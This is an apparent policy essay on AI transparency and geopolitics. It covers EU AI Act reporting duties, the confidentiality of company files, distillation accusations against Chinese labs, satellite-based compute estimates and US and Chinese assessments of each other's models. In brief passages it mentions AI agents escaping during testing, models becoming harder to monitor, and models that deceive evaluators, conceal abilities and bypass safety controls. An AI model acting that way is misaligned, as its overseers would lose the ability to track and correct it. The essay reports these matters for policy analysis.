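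*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises those questions. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A truthful answer to the last question would interest any government worried about losing track of AI progress, but only the EU is entitled to one. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission had received replies from both companies by 24 November.

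In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. It relied on unnamed sources, and a spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

A legal dispute will affect how much Brussels can learn about unreleased models. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the summer's incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the AI Office would mostly hear about an internal model after something had gone wrong. KultureGeek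 points out that Article 55 also refers to risks from a model's development, which could support a broader reading.

### Could the files leak?

Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who receives this information to respect trade secrets and to protect the files with adequate cybersecurity. The Code confirms that Article 78 covers whatever companies send under the safety chapter. The Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under agreements that guarantee confidentiality.

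Member states see less than the AI Office. They can obtain the rougher figures in the documentation form if they need them for their own supervision. They may also receive incident reports directly, since under the Code these go to national authorities "as applicable". General knowledge spreads more easily than documents. Uuk reports that on 18 November the Commission briefed the AI Board, on which the member states sit, about technological developments. Two days earlier the AI Office had briefed an advisory forum of outside organisations on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Even if neither briefing drew on confidential files, officials who have read such files will find it hard to keep what they know entirely out of these conversations.

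The EU's 27 member states differ considerably in their relations with Moscow and Beijing. But the rougher figures would be of only modest value to a spy in a national ministry. The AI Office's collection of Model Reports is a far better target, because it covers several leading American companies in a common format.

A thief might value the section on security more than the technical advances. Companies must describe all their security measures, attach any available outside reviews, and explain where they have replaced the Code's listed measures with others. They must also state which attackers their defences should stop. The Code's glossary describes one kind of outside attacker as roughly ten skilled professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A major intelligence service has far more, and could learn from a stolen report whether the company had planned for an attacker with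 such resources.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the Commission protects these files. When journalists asked in May 2026 what precautions it would take if companies gave its officials access to powerful models, the spokesman promised the necessary security measures but gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Such reticence is normal and isn't evidence of weak security.

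The rule that the AI Office may request only what it needs is probably the strongest protection for the documentation form, because the Office can't leak figures it never collected. The Model Report has no such protection, so its secrecy depends on the Office's defences and on companies writing in general terms. The weights never leave the developer, so a leak couldn't give anyone a working model. It could still help a rival shorten its research or plan a theft of the weights. That risk seems worth taking seriously, though it is smaller than the risk of a break-in at the companies.

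The AI Office comes fairly close to the third party that Coe and Vaynman have in mind. It isn't American, it sees reports without commercial redactions, and it could state publicly whether a company complied without revealing how. However, Beijing might not consider it neutral, and much of what it knows is unverified. In an open letter to EU leaders described by Uuk, several civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about things like compute use and test results. Until it can, an EU statement that a company complied would largely repeat what the company had told it.

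### What Washington has limited

The American government has publicly restricted Europe's access to models, but there is no public sign that it has tried to stop companies from sending their reports to the EU. According to Bloomberg, Donald Trump has more broadly accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could add to the tension.

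At the start of June 2026, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model. ENISA was the first EU body to receive it, according to PYMNTS (*EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*, 2026). On 12 June Anthropic announced that the US Department of Commerce had ordered it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer (Hendrix, *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, 2026). Some early testers, including the security firm Dragos, kept access to the older preview version, but ENISA lost access (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). Virkkunen raised the matter with the Trump administration.

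Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, relaying a Politico report, describes a later White House request that OpenAI and Anthropic keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official called this the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations and did not give it to the institute, but the institute had tested OpenAI's Astra before its release. Britain is outside the EU and its institute relies on voluntary access, so the request did not conflict with any legal duty.

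Limiting access to a model can also reduce what its developer must report. If a company offers a model only to Americans, the model isn't on the European market, so the company probably doesn't have to file a Model Report. The US government could therefore keep information about a model from the EU by restricting access, without mentioning documents. This might not work for Mythos 5.1, because Fable 5.1 is the same model with extra safeguards. The Safety and Security Chapter generally counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model, so a report on Fable 5.1 in Europe should cover what Mythos 5.1 can do.

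A direct legal ban would be more effective. The June order took effect within a day and applied even to Anthropic's own staff. If the Commerce Department issued a similar order about technical descriptions, companies could probably cite Measure 7.7 to black out the passages on new architectures and scaling laws without breaking the Code.

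## What could a rival learn without these documents?

If the American government ordered companies to redact their reports, foreign governments would still learn a good deal about American AI. They could use the models on sale, read other people's tests of them, hire staff who had worked on them, photograph the datacentres and spy. Company reports are useful to a rival only for what they add to these sources.

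### Using the models

The simplest way to learn what a model can do is to open an account. A foreign ministry can then run its own tests, including ones no company would publish, such as how well the model handles the ministry's language and paperwork. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but the company's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers who evade the ban on a large scale.

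Using a model through an account is a poor way to learn about its dangerous abilities, because the public version refuses many of the relevant requests. The system card is a better source, because the developer can test versions without the safeguards.

Independent testers compare models they don't sell. In November 2025, for example, Epoch AI (2025) ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on some of its benchmarks. Such results can correct a company's own figures, as MathArena's did for Opus 4.6. But testers usually have to wait for a model's release unless its developer gives them early access, as four companies did for METR.

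Chinese developers often release open-weight models, which a foreign government can study without the developer watching and with the safeguards removed. American and British officials jointly tested one such model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, in July and found its hacking skills well below the frontier, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Downloading a model also reveals its exact size and architecture, but not its training data or training compute. The leading American model cards omit size and architecture. The US government therefore depends much less on Chinese companies' documents than the Chinese government does on those of American companies.

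Outsiders can even get some idea of how much people use a model, though companies disclose very little about this. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cite figures from OpenRouter, which tracks the use of many companies' models. By those figures, Chinese models had led American ones in weekly use for 19 weeks by early September. These figures are weak evidence of the models' abilities, since cheap models attract heavy use.

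### Copying a model through its answers

Access to a model also makes distillation possible. A developer sends a stronger "teacher" model many questions, then trains a weaker "student" model on the answers to copy the teacher's abilities. Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation is usually legitimate. Google, whose researchers developed the method in 2015, uses it to make its small Flash models from larger ones. The dispute concerns companies that distil a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service.

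Toner, who leads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, says distillation can't copy a whole model. It lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training, mainly by supplying good data. The developer gains part of an ability without learning how the original company produced it.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. It said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It also said some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is fairly strong if Anthropic has described it accurately, but outsiders can't check it because the company published its conclusions without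 the underlying records.

Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to a House committee the same month about signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models. Anthropic later told senators that Alibaba had carried out 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, more than the other three combined (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*).

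The MiniMax case shows that a competitor can notice a better model without a system card. When Anthropic released a new Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so an American company could also see which abilities a Chinese one was working on, months before any Chinese document might have mentioned them.

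The White House took up the complaint on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science and technology adviser, sent government departments a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation (Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). He named no companies. He also conceded that the copies don't match the full capabilities of the originals (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill to create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*).

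In July Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot denied that this explained the model's performance and credited original changes to its architecture, according to *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* in The Indian Express. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Bloomberg it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on GPT.

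On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to build their models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They also said that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data it had obtained this way. They were cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness" (The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

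In July, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. In September, it called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused the United States of a double standard and promised countermeasures against any sanctions. Chen and Li add that the three agencies gave no evidence for their claims.

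The Chinese companies very probably tried to distil American models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported detecting such attempts, and Toner, who warns against overreacting, calls the evidence strong. How much the copying helped is much less clear. Toner judged in April, from public information, that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. Five months later the agencies said the opposite, and they may have evidence they haven't published. Anthropic has a stake in the answer, since it argues that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is and so strengthens the case for limiting chip exports.

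Nobody can distil a model they can't query, but even models sold with extra safeguards are within reach. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions only one case of misuse involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, and that case was distillation.

### Papers, people and theft

Distillation gives a laboratory training data, but the laboratory needs what Toner calls algorithmic secrets to learn how a rival designs and trains its models. These are details such as a model's architecture or the sequence of steps in its training. Some are published in research papers, as Google's original distillation method was. Researchers take others with them when they change jobs, sometimes to another country. Toner says such a secret may be only a few sentences long, so a new employee can bring it without copying a file.

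Spies can get the same material. In 2023 an intruder broke into OpenAI's internal messaging channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, became the first person convicted of AI-related economic espionage in the United States. Much of what he took concerned Google's AI chips. Toner thinks stealing the weights of a leading model, a file of several terabytes, would be difficult but possible.

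Toner concludes from these cases that, because companies already keep sensitive information on computers that spies may reach, the risk of sharing a fact is only the risk that sharing adds. This argument is good for Beijing or Moscow, which have large intelligence services, but weaker for governments that lack the means to break in. A published system card gives those governments information that a larger state might have stolen.

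### From satellite photographs to computing power

Outsiders need company safety documents least for learning about computing power, which they can start to estimate from company accounts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI chips, based on financial reports and analysts' estimates. The estimated total passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, with each unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sales figures don't show where the chips are, so Epoch AI also studies individual datacentres, using methods explained in its *Methodology*.

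The researchers first have to find the site. After reading press reports that Amazon had datacentres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and a nearby electricity substation distinguish an AI datacentre from a warehouse.

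Air-quality permits are another source of information. American datacentres normally need one because their diesel generators pollute. The application gives the number and capacity of the generators, and often includes blueprints. Companies and a grid operator have also announced some large projects.

The third step turns pictures into megawatts. Computers give off the electricity they use as heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power they can draw. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, size and fans. It then calculates:

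IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from sources such as lighting and power supplies. An image of one building at Google's datacentre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from these details. A permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

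The last step goes from megawatts to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and other computing equipment. A photograph can't show which chips are inside, so unless the company has said, Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened. It then multiplies the number of chips by each chip's published speed and divides by the speed of an H100.

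Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives figures of 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents for the whole site as of September 2026. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which would put Omaha between about 170 and 330 megawatts. The computing figure is less certain because it also depends on identifying the chips. Epoch AI expects Omaha to have 4.5 times as much computing power by late 2028 while using 1.7 times as much electricity, because newer chips are more efficient. A ministry that tracked only power lines would miss most of the growth in computing power.

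Epoch AI checks its estimates against each other where it can. For the Stargate datacentre in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts of total power per building, and Epoch settled on 147. It also makes mistakes, and once put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an implausible 1.5 gigawatts because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor cooling to measure.

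The database is still far from complete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that the first 13 sites, all American, held about 2.5 million of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents. By December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of world capacity, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. In November it published a report on Huawei's Horinger datacentre in China, listed on its *AI data centers* page. But access to permits varies by country, and without them outsiders know less about what a site will become. Intelligence services can probably learn more, since they have their own satellites.

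None of these methods reveals what a company does with its computers. Omaha's estimated chips, running at their full theoretical speed, would take about three days to reach the 10^26 operations at which California's law starts to apply. Real training is slower, but Google clearly has many times the capacity needed. Outsiders can't see how much of that capacity went into one model, or even be sure who uses the site. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. If companies published their training compute, rivals would get information they can't get from satellites.

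### Models that outsiders cannot use

A government cannot use or download an unreleased model, so it can learn about it only from spies, people with inside access and the company's own documents. This is partly true even of the American government. Toner told senators that Congress and the executive branch have little visibility into advanced AI, and that companies decide what to reveal about its progress and when.

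Mythos Preview is a weaker example than it first appears. Since April, Anthropic has extended access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*. An allied government could ask one of these organisations what the model can do, and a hostile government could try to recruit someone who uses it. No such organisations have access to Model 2, so Anthropic's August risk report is almost the only public evidence that it exists.

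Documents matter even more for learning how a company uses AI internally. Satellites can show that a company has doubled its computing power, but not whether the new machines serve customers or do research. No outside benchmark measures what share of Anthropic's research Claude leads. A former employee might describe it, and a spy reading internal messages might form a good idea of it, but neither can provide a figure every few months. Outsiders can't check the company's figure, though, so a government would have to judge the danger of an intelligence explosion on its least verifiable evidence.

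Safety documents reveal much less about what the company's own government does with AI. The Next Web, citing TechTimes, reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos, and that unnamed sources said the agency could use it to attack networks in countries such as China and Iran. Journalists uncovered this, and the model's system card doesn't mention it. Companies are more forthcoming about foreign governments that misuse their products. In September, Anthropic described an operation, which it considered consistent with Russian state espionage, that used Claude against Ukrainian and European government targets. Anthropic could see this only because the operators used its model, and it would not see Chinese soldiers running DeepSeek on their own computers.

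The table compares system cards, safety frameworks and risk reports with the other sources, for each of the five kinds of fact.

| What a government wants to know | Other sources | Role of company safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| What the models can do | accounts, independent tests, downloaded weights | one source among several for released models; main source for unreleased models and for dangerous abilities that safeguards hide |
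| How their makers built them | research papers, downloaded weights, staff moves, espionage | one source among several, and a minor one |
| How much computing power supports them | satellite images, permits, company accounts, chip sales | no source, in the case of the leading American developers |
| How fast AI is speeding up AI research | former staff, outside reviewers whom companies admit, espionage | main source, but very hard to check |
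| What the state or its armed forces do with the results | procurement records, military research papers, journalism, espionage | almost no source on the company's own government; one source among several on foreign governments that misuse its models |

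## How have governments read what the other side's companies publish?

Governments seldom explain what they concluded from a foreign company's documents. For China, the public evidence consists of press commentary, essays from state institutes, anonymous comments by officials and one signed article by a minister. The American record is fuller because a government agency publishes its tests of Chinese models.

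### Chinese commentary on Mythos

Some people in China call Claude "anti-China AI" because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports limits on chip exports. Chinese technology writers still took the April announcement seriously. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions, found few commentators who loudly doubted Anthropic's claims and described the mood as slightly grudging esteem.

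An op-ed in GeekPark, a technology outlet, defended Anthropic's decision to describe the model without releasing it, arguing that the warning would push others to improve their defences, while a release could cause a catastrophe. It also discussed Anthropic's accidental release in March of nearly 2,000 files of source code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and cited a security researcher who thought the leak would help America's adversaries catch up.

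Cyber Zen Heart, a popular commentary account, studied the pricing of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic planned to charge its partners $25 for every million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. The account also knew, partly from leaked documents reported by Fortune, that Mythos formed a fourth tier above Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. It concluded that the model was far enough ahead of Opus to need its own price band.

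Founder Park, a GeekPark publication for entrepreneurs, was more pessimistic. Until then, people had assumed that companies would sell their best models to anyone who could pay. If they stopped, weaker laboratories could no longer distil those models and would find it harder even to learn how they worked. Founder Park also expected the leading companies to become more secretive internally, and it took the detailed announcement as a sign that less information would follow.

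On 17 April China Electronics News (2026) traced the story back to a draft blog post that a configuration error at Anthropic had exposed. It reported that people in the industry considered Mythos the equivalent of a nuclear weapon in cyberspace. It also wrongly described Mythos as a specialised security model. Anthropic had said that some of the model's hacking ability emerged from general improvements, without deliberate training. The mistake matters to a defence planner because a rival has to decide to build a specialised weapon, but an ability that emerges by itself will probably appear in every strong enough model, including Chinese ones.

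According to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"* (2026), the founder of the security company 360 also called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" at a conference in June. He said China needed its own system for cyber attack and defence, and then pitched his company's. *Security Plan for AI Threats* (2026), by NSFOCUS, another Chinese company that sells security services, states that Mythos completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures probably come from the published results of Britain's AI Security Institute, which uses the same simulation.

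Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, gives a more official view in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026). Li relies on The Economist for the importance of the event, which the magazine had called a turning point in history. Li interprets Anthropic's chosen users, who include the American and British governments, Apple and Google, as an exclusive club that helps to contain China. Li also writes that the newest models can penetrate critical sectors such as energy and national defence. Anthropic's system card was more guarded because Mythos Preview had failed on a test range that simulated industrial control equipment, a result Li does not mention.

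### What Chinese officials said

By August the worry had reached the government, according to *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources. Officials in Beijing thought the United States might use Mythos as an offensive weapon, and asked why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. They were drawing up responses, such as sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted against Chinese developers. Sanctions would do little immediate harm to Anthropic, which does not operate in China.

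Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that the concern was part of a broader worry that American AI companies could collect their customers' data and share it with the government or the military. System cards offer little evidence about this. Bloomberg's sources did not say what the officials had read. Anthropic's announcement could explain the complaint about access, but the fear of attack also depends on a judgement about American intentions.

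The clearest official statement came from Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, in an article published on 13 September in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the country's internet regulator. According to *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), he wrote that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber marked a point at which AI was making it much more efficient to find software flaws and develop malware, which he saw as a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Hacking was the second of the six risks he listed. The first was political and included hostile forces using AI to spread rumours.

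In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) had presented GPT-5.5-Cyber very differently, as a limited preview for people who defend computer systems. Both descriptions are fair, because defenders and attackers both start by finding the flaw. The minister's general warning also resembled one from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which had said in June that frontier models could change cyber operations within months. Martin writes that reports of software flaws had since reached record levels, but cyberattacks had not risen in proportion.

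Chen Yixin's examples suggest he was not following the companies' latest documents closely. He named two models that had been public knowledge since the spring, but not GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched ten days earlier with a Critical rating. But he may have finished the article before Astra's launch, or picked names his readers would recognise.

A day after his article, the internet regulator released a new version of its AI governance framework. According to The Indian Express, the framework warns of models that deceive evaluators, conceal their abilities and bypass safety controls. American system cards describe such behaviour, but Chinese officials did not need them to learn about it. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory had tested about 20 Chinese and Western models and, as Import AI reported, reached conclusions similar to those of Western laboratories, so it is hard to tell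 how much American disclosure influenced the framework.

The table shows where the main Chinese claims about Mythos seem to have come from.

| Claim | Apparent basis |
|---|---|
| It can find and exploit software flaws on its own | Anthropic's announcement |
| It belongs to a new tier above Opus | Anthropic's announcement and leaked documents |
| It can sometimes complete a 32-step attack | tests by outsiders |
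| It is comparable to a nuclear weapon | a phrase from the Chinese security industry |
| It is part of an effort to contain China | inference from Anthropic's choice of users |
| The United States may use it against China | inference about American intentions |

### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, tests Chinese models whose weights it can download. For NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), CAISI staff ran the model on cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. They reproduced the company's published score on a science test, so they could be fairly sure they had set the model up correctly.

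CAISI used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to its choice in advance, and two of the nine used questions that are not public. To combine the scores, it adapted a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

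p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converted the models' abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were therefore more than ten times higher than V4's.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 was about as capable as GPT-5 and therefore eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, V4 appeared to match models only two months old. Both results can be accurate because they come from different tests. V4 scored 96% or 97% on CAISI's three mathematics tests, close to GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private software test, V4 scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

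DeepSeek was more modest in its prose. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that the company admits in its technical paper to trailing the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". An analyst who read that sentence would have come closer to CAISI's answer than one who only compared the scores.

Because CAISI has the model weights, it can also study things that no company report would cover. It found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, according to NIST. Politicians can oversimplify such findings. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

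NIST published a later test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July, about a week after Moonshot launched the model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 averaged 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20.

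On The Last Ones, however, K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. That is close to the 16 steps that NSFOCUS reported for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. If the testing conditions were similar, K3 was about five months behind on this measure. The British institute judged that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, and testers had concluded nearly the same about Mythos Preview in April. K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

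### The CNAS assessment

*Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, drew on a wider range of material: public benchmarks, model cards, reports on hacking campaigns, patents and military procurement records. Remler concluded that Chinese models could already help with individual stages of a cyberattack but still needed human guidance for complex ones. He estimated that they had trailed the American frontier by 3 to 12 months over the previous two years.

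Remler found almost nothing about some of the dangers in the companies' own documents, and no Chinese technical paper mentioned tests for biological risks. Outside tests provided some of the missing information. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on the text questions in SecureBio's virology test, well above the specialists' average. Other researchers found that newer versions of Tencent's Hunyuan models refused only 6% of harmful biology questions, down from 98% for earlier versions. Across several companies, refusal rates recovered only after public benchmarks had exposed the fall. Remler infers that developers adjust their models to suit the published tests.

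His chart of hacking scores may overstate the American lead, because it takes several American results from the companies' own system cards and many Chinese results from standardised outside tests. The American companies used better supporting software, which raises scores on the same tasks, as he acknowledges in a note. Elsewhere he errs in the Chinese models' favour. He puts the leading ones at about 50% on SWE-Bench Pro, but later writes that the same scores suggest they can handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks.

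Remler mainly argues that the size of the American lead is the wrong thing to watch, because a Chinese model that can run a cyberattack by itself endangers Americans even if an American model does it better. He wants the Commerce Department to publish an assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. When he wrote, it had published three, each weeks or months late. The Kimi K3 test was much quicker but still took longer than 72 hours.

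### Each side is open about different things

SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, tried to measure how much Chinese companies publish about safety. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, the firm could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases (3.6%). In nine of those (1.1% of all the models), the result was available at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

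A result counted only if it concerned a named model and reported something specific, such as the model's resistance to misuse, its handling of private data or its dangerous abilities. A general statement that the company had tested the model did not count. The rule was fairly generous, since a score for offensive language counted as much as a test of whether the model would help with biological weapons. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

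The count would miss any tests that companies keep private, and China requires public AI services to pass a government security review before launch, so Beijing probably knows more than the public does. The total of 857 may also include many minor versions. Alibaba's Qwen3 family alone has 32 models, by Remler's count. The results show that model-specific safety disclosure is rare in China, but SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American companies, so they can't show how much rarer it is than in the United States.

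Chinese companies are much more open about the models themselves. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, finds that most Chinese laboratories publish their code and weights. According to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*, nearly every notable Chinese model of 2025 was open. Outsiders know that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters but can only guess at the size of Mythos. When Moonshot launched K3, it also announced two changes to the architecture that made it more efficient (Laurie Chen 2026, *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*).

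| Subject | Leading American developers | Leading Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | withhold those of their best models | often publish them |
| Size and architecture | withhold them | often publish them |
| Training hardware and cost | disclose little | disclose little |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | publish them in detail | seldom publish them |
| AI's share of their own research | Anthropic publishes an index | MiniMax has published one estimate |

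Chinese AI companies generally disclose little about the chips they use, which is the information Washington wants for its export controls. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026) checked the 4,000 most downloaded open-weight models and found that developers seldom say which chips they used. Zhipu was the only notable laboratory it could confirm had trained on Huawei chips. DeepSeek's disclosure of its training data is also incomplete. The company has acknowledged that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied deliberately adding such answers in the final phase of pretraining. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that DeepSeek still does not make clear which data it collected itself and which came from existing datasets.

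MiniMax said in March that its M2.7 model had handled 30% to 50% of the work of its own development, Remler reports. The estimate is relevant to the fear of a runaway breakthrough, but it came with a product launch and "work" could mean many things, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's later 26%.

Commercial position explains much of the pattern. A company with the best model earns money by keeping secret how it was built, and its customers and regulators want to hear about the dangers. A company that is behind can win users by giving its model away. Luong describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users.

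Open weights let American officials discover that the benchmarks DeepSeek chose made V4 look better than it was. But open weights reveal very little about what a Chinese company is worried about, which risks it has looked for, or what it is building next.

### Why Americans still worry about Chinese progress

Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, argues in ChinaTalk that American beliefs about Chinese AI have not settled, despite so much available evidence. She was responding to a September 2026 essay in which Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

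Her explanation is that benchmarks do not drive the fear. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has consistently put Chinese models months behind. People respond by pointing to something else, such as China's engineers, its electricity, its data or the popularity of its open models. Qian thinks most of these are irrelevant to the frontier or rest on misreadings:

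- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks.
- Well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- Beijing treats data as a strategic asset, but only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so laboratories in both countries train on much the same material.

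She says people mistake ambitions for achievements and single examples for the whole picture. If she is right, better disclosure by Chinese companies would do little to calm Washington. Her evidence for the psychological part of the argument is mostly conversations, so it is suggestive at best. But Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar observation in July. In *On Kimi K3*, he thought people wanted to relive the shock of DeepSeek's success, although K3 was at least four months behind and its preliminary score on the Epoch index fell exactly on the Chinese trend.

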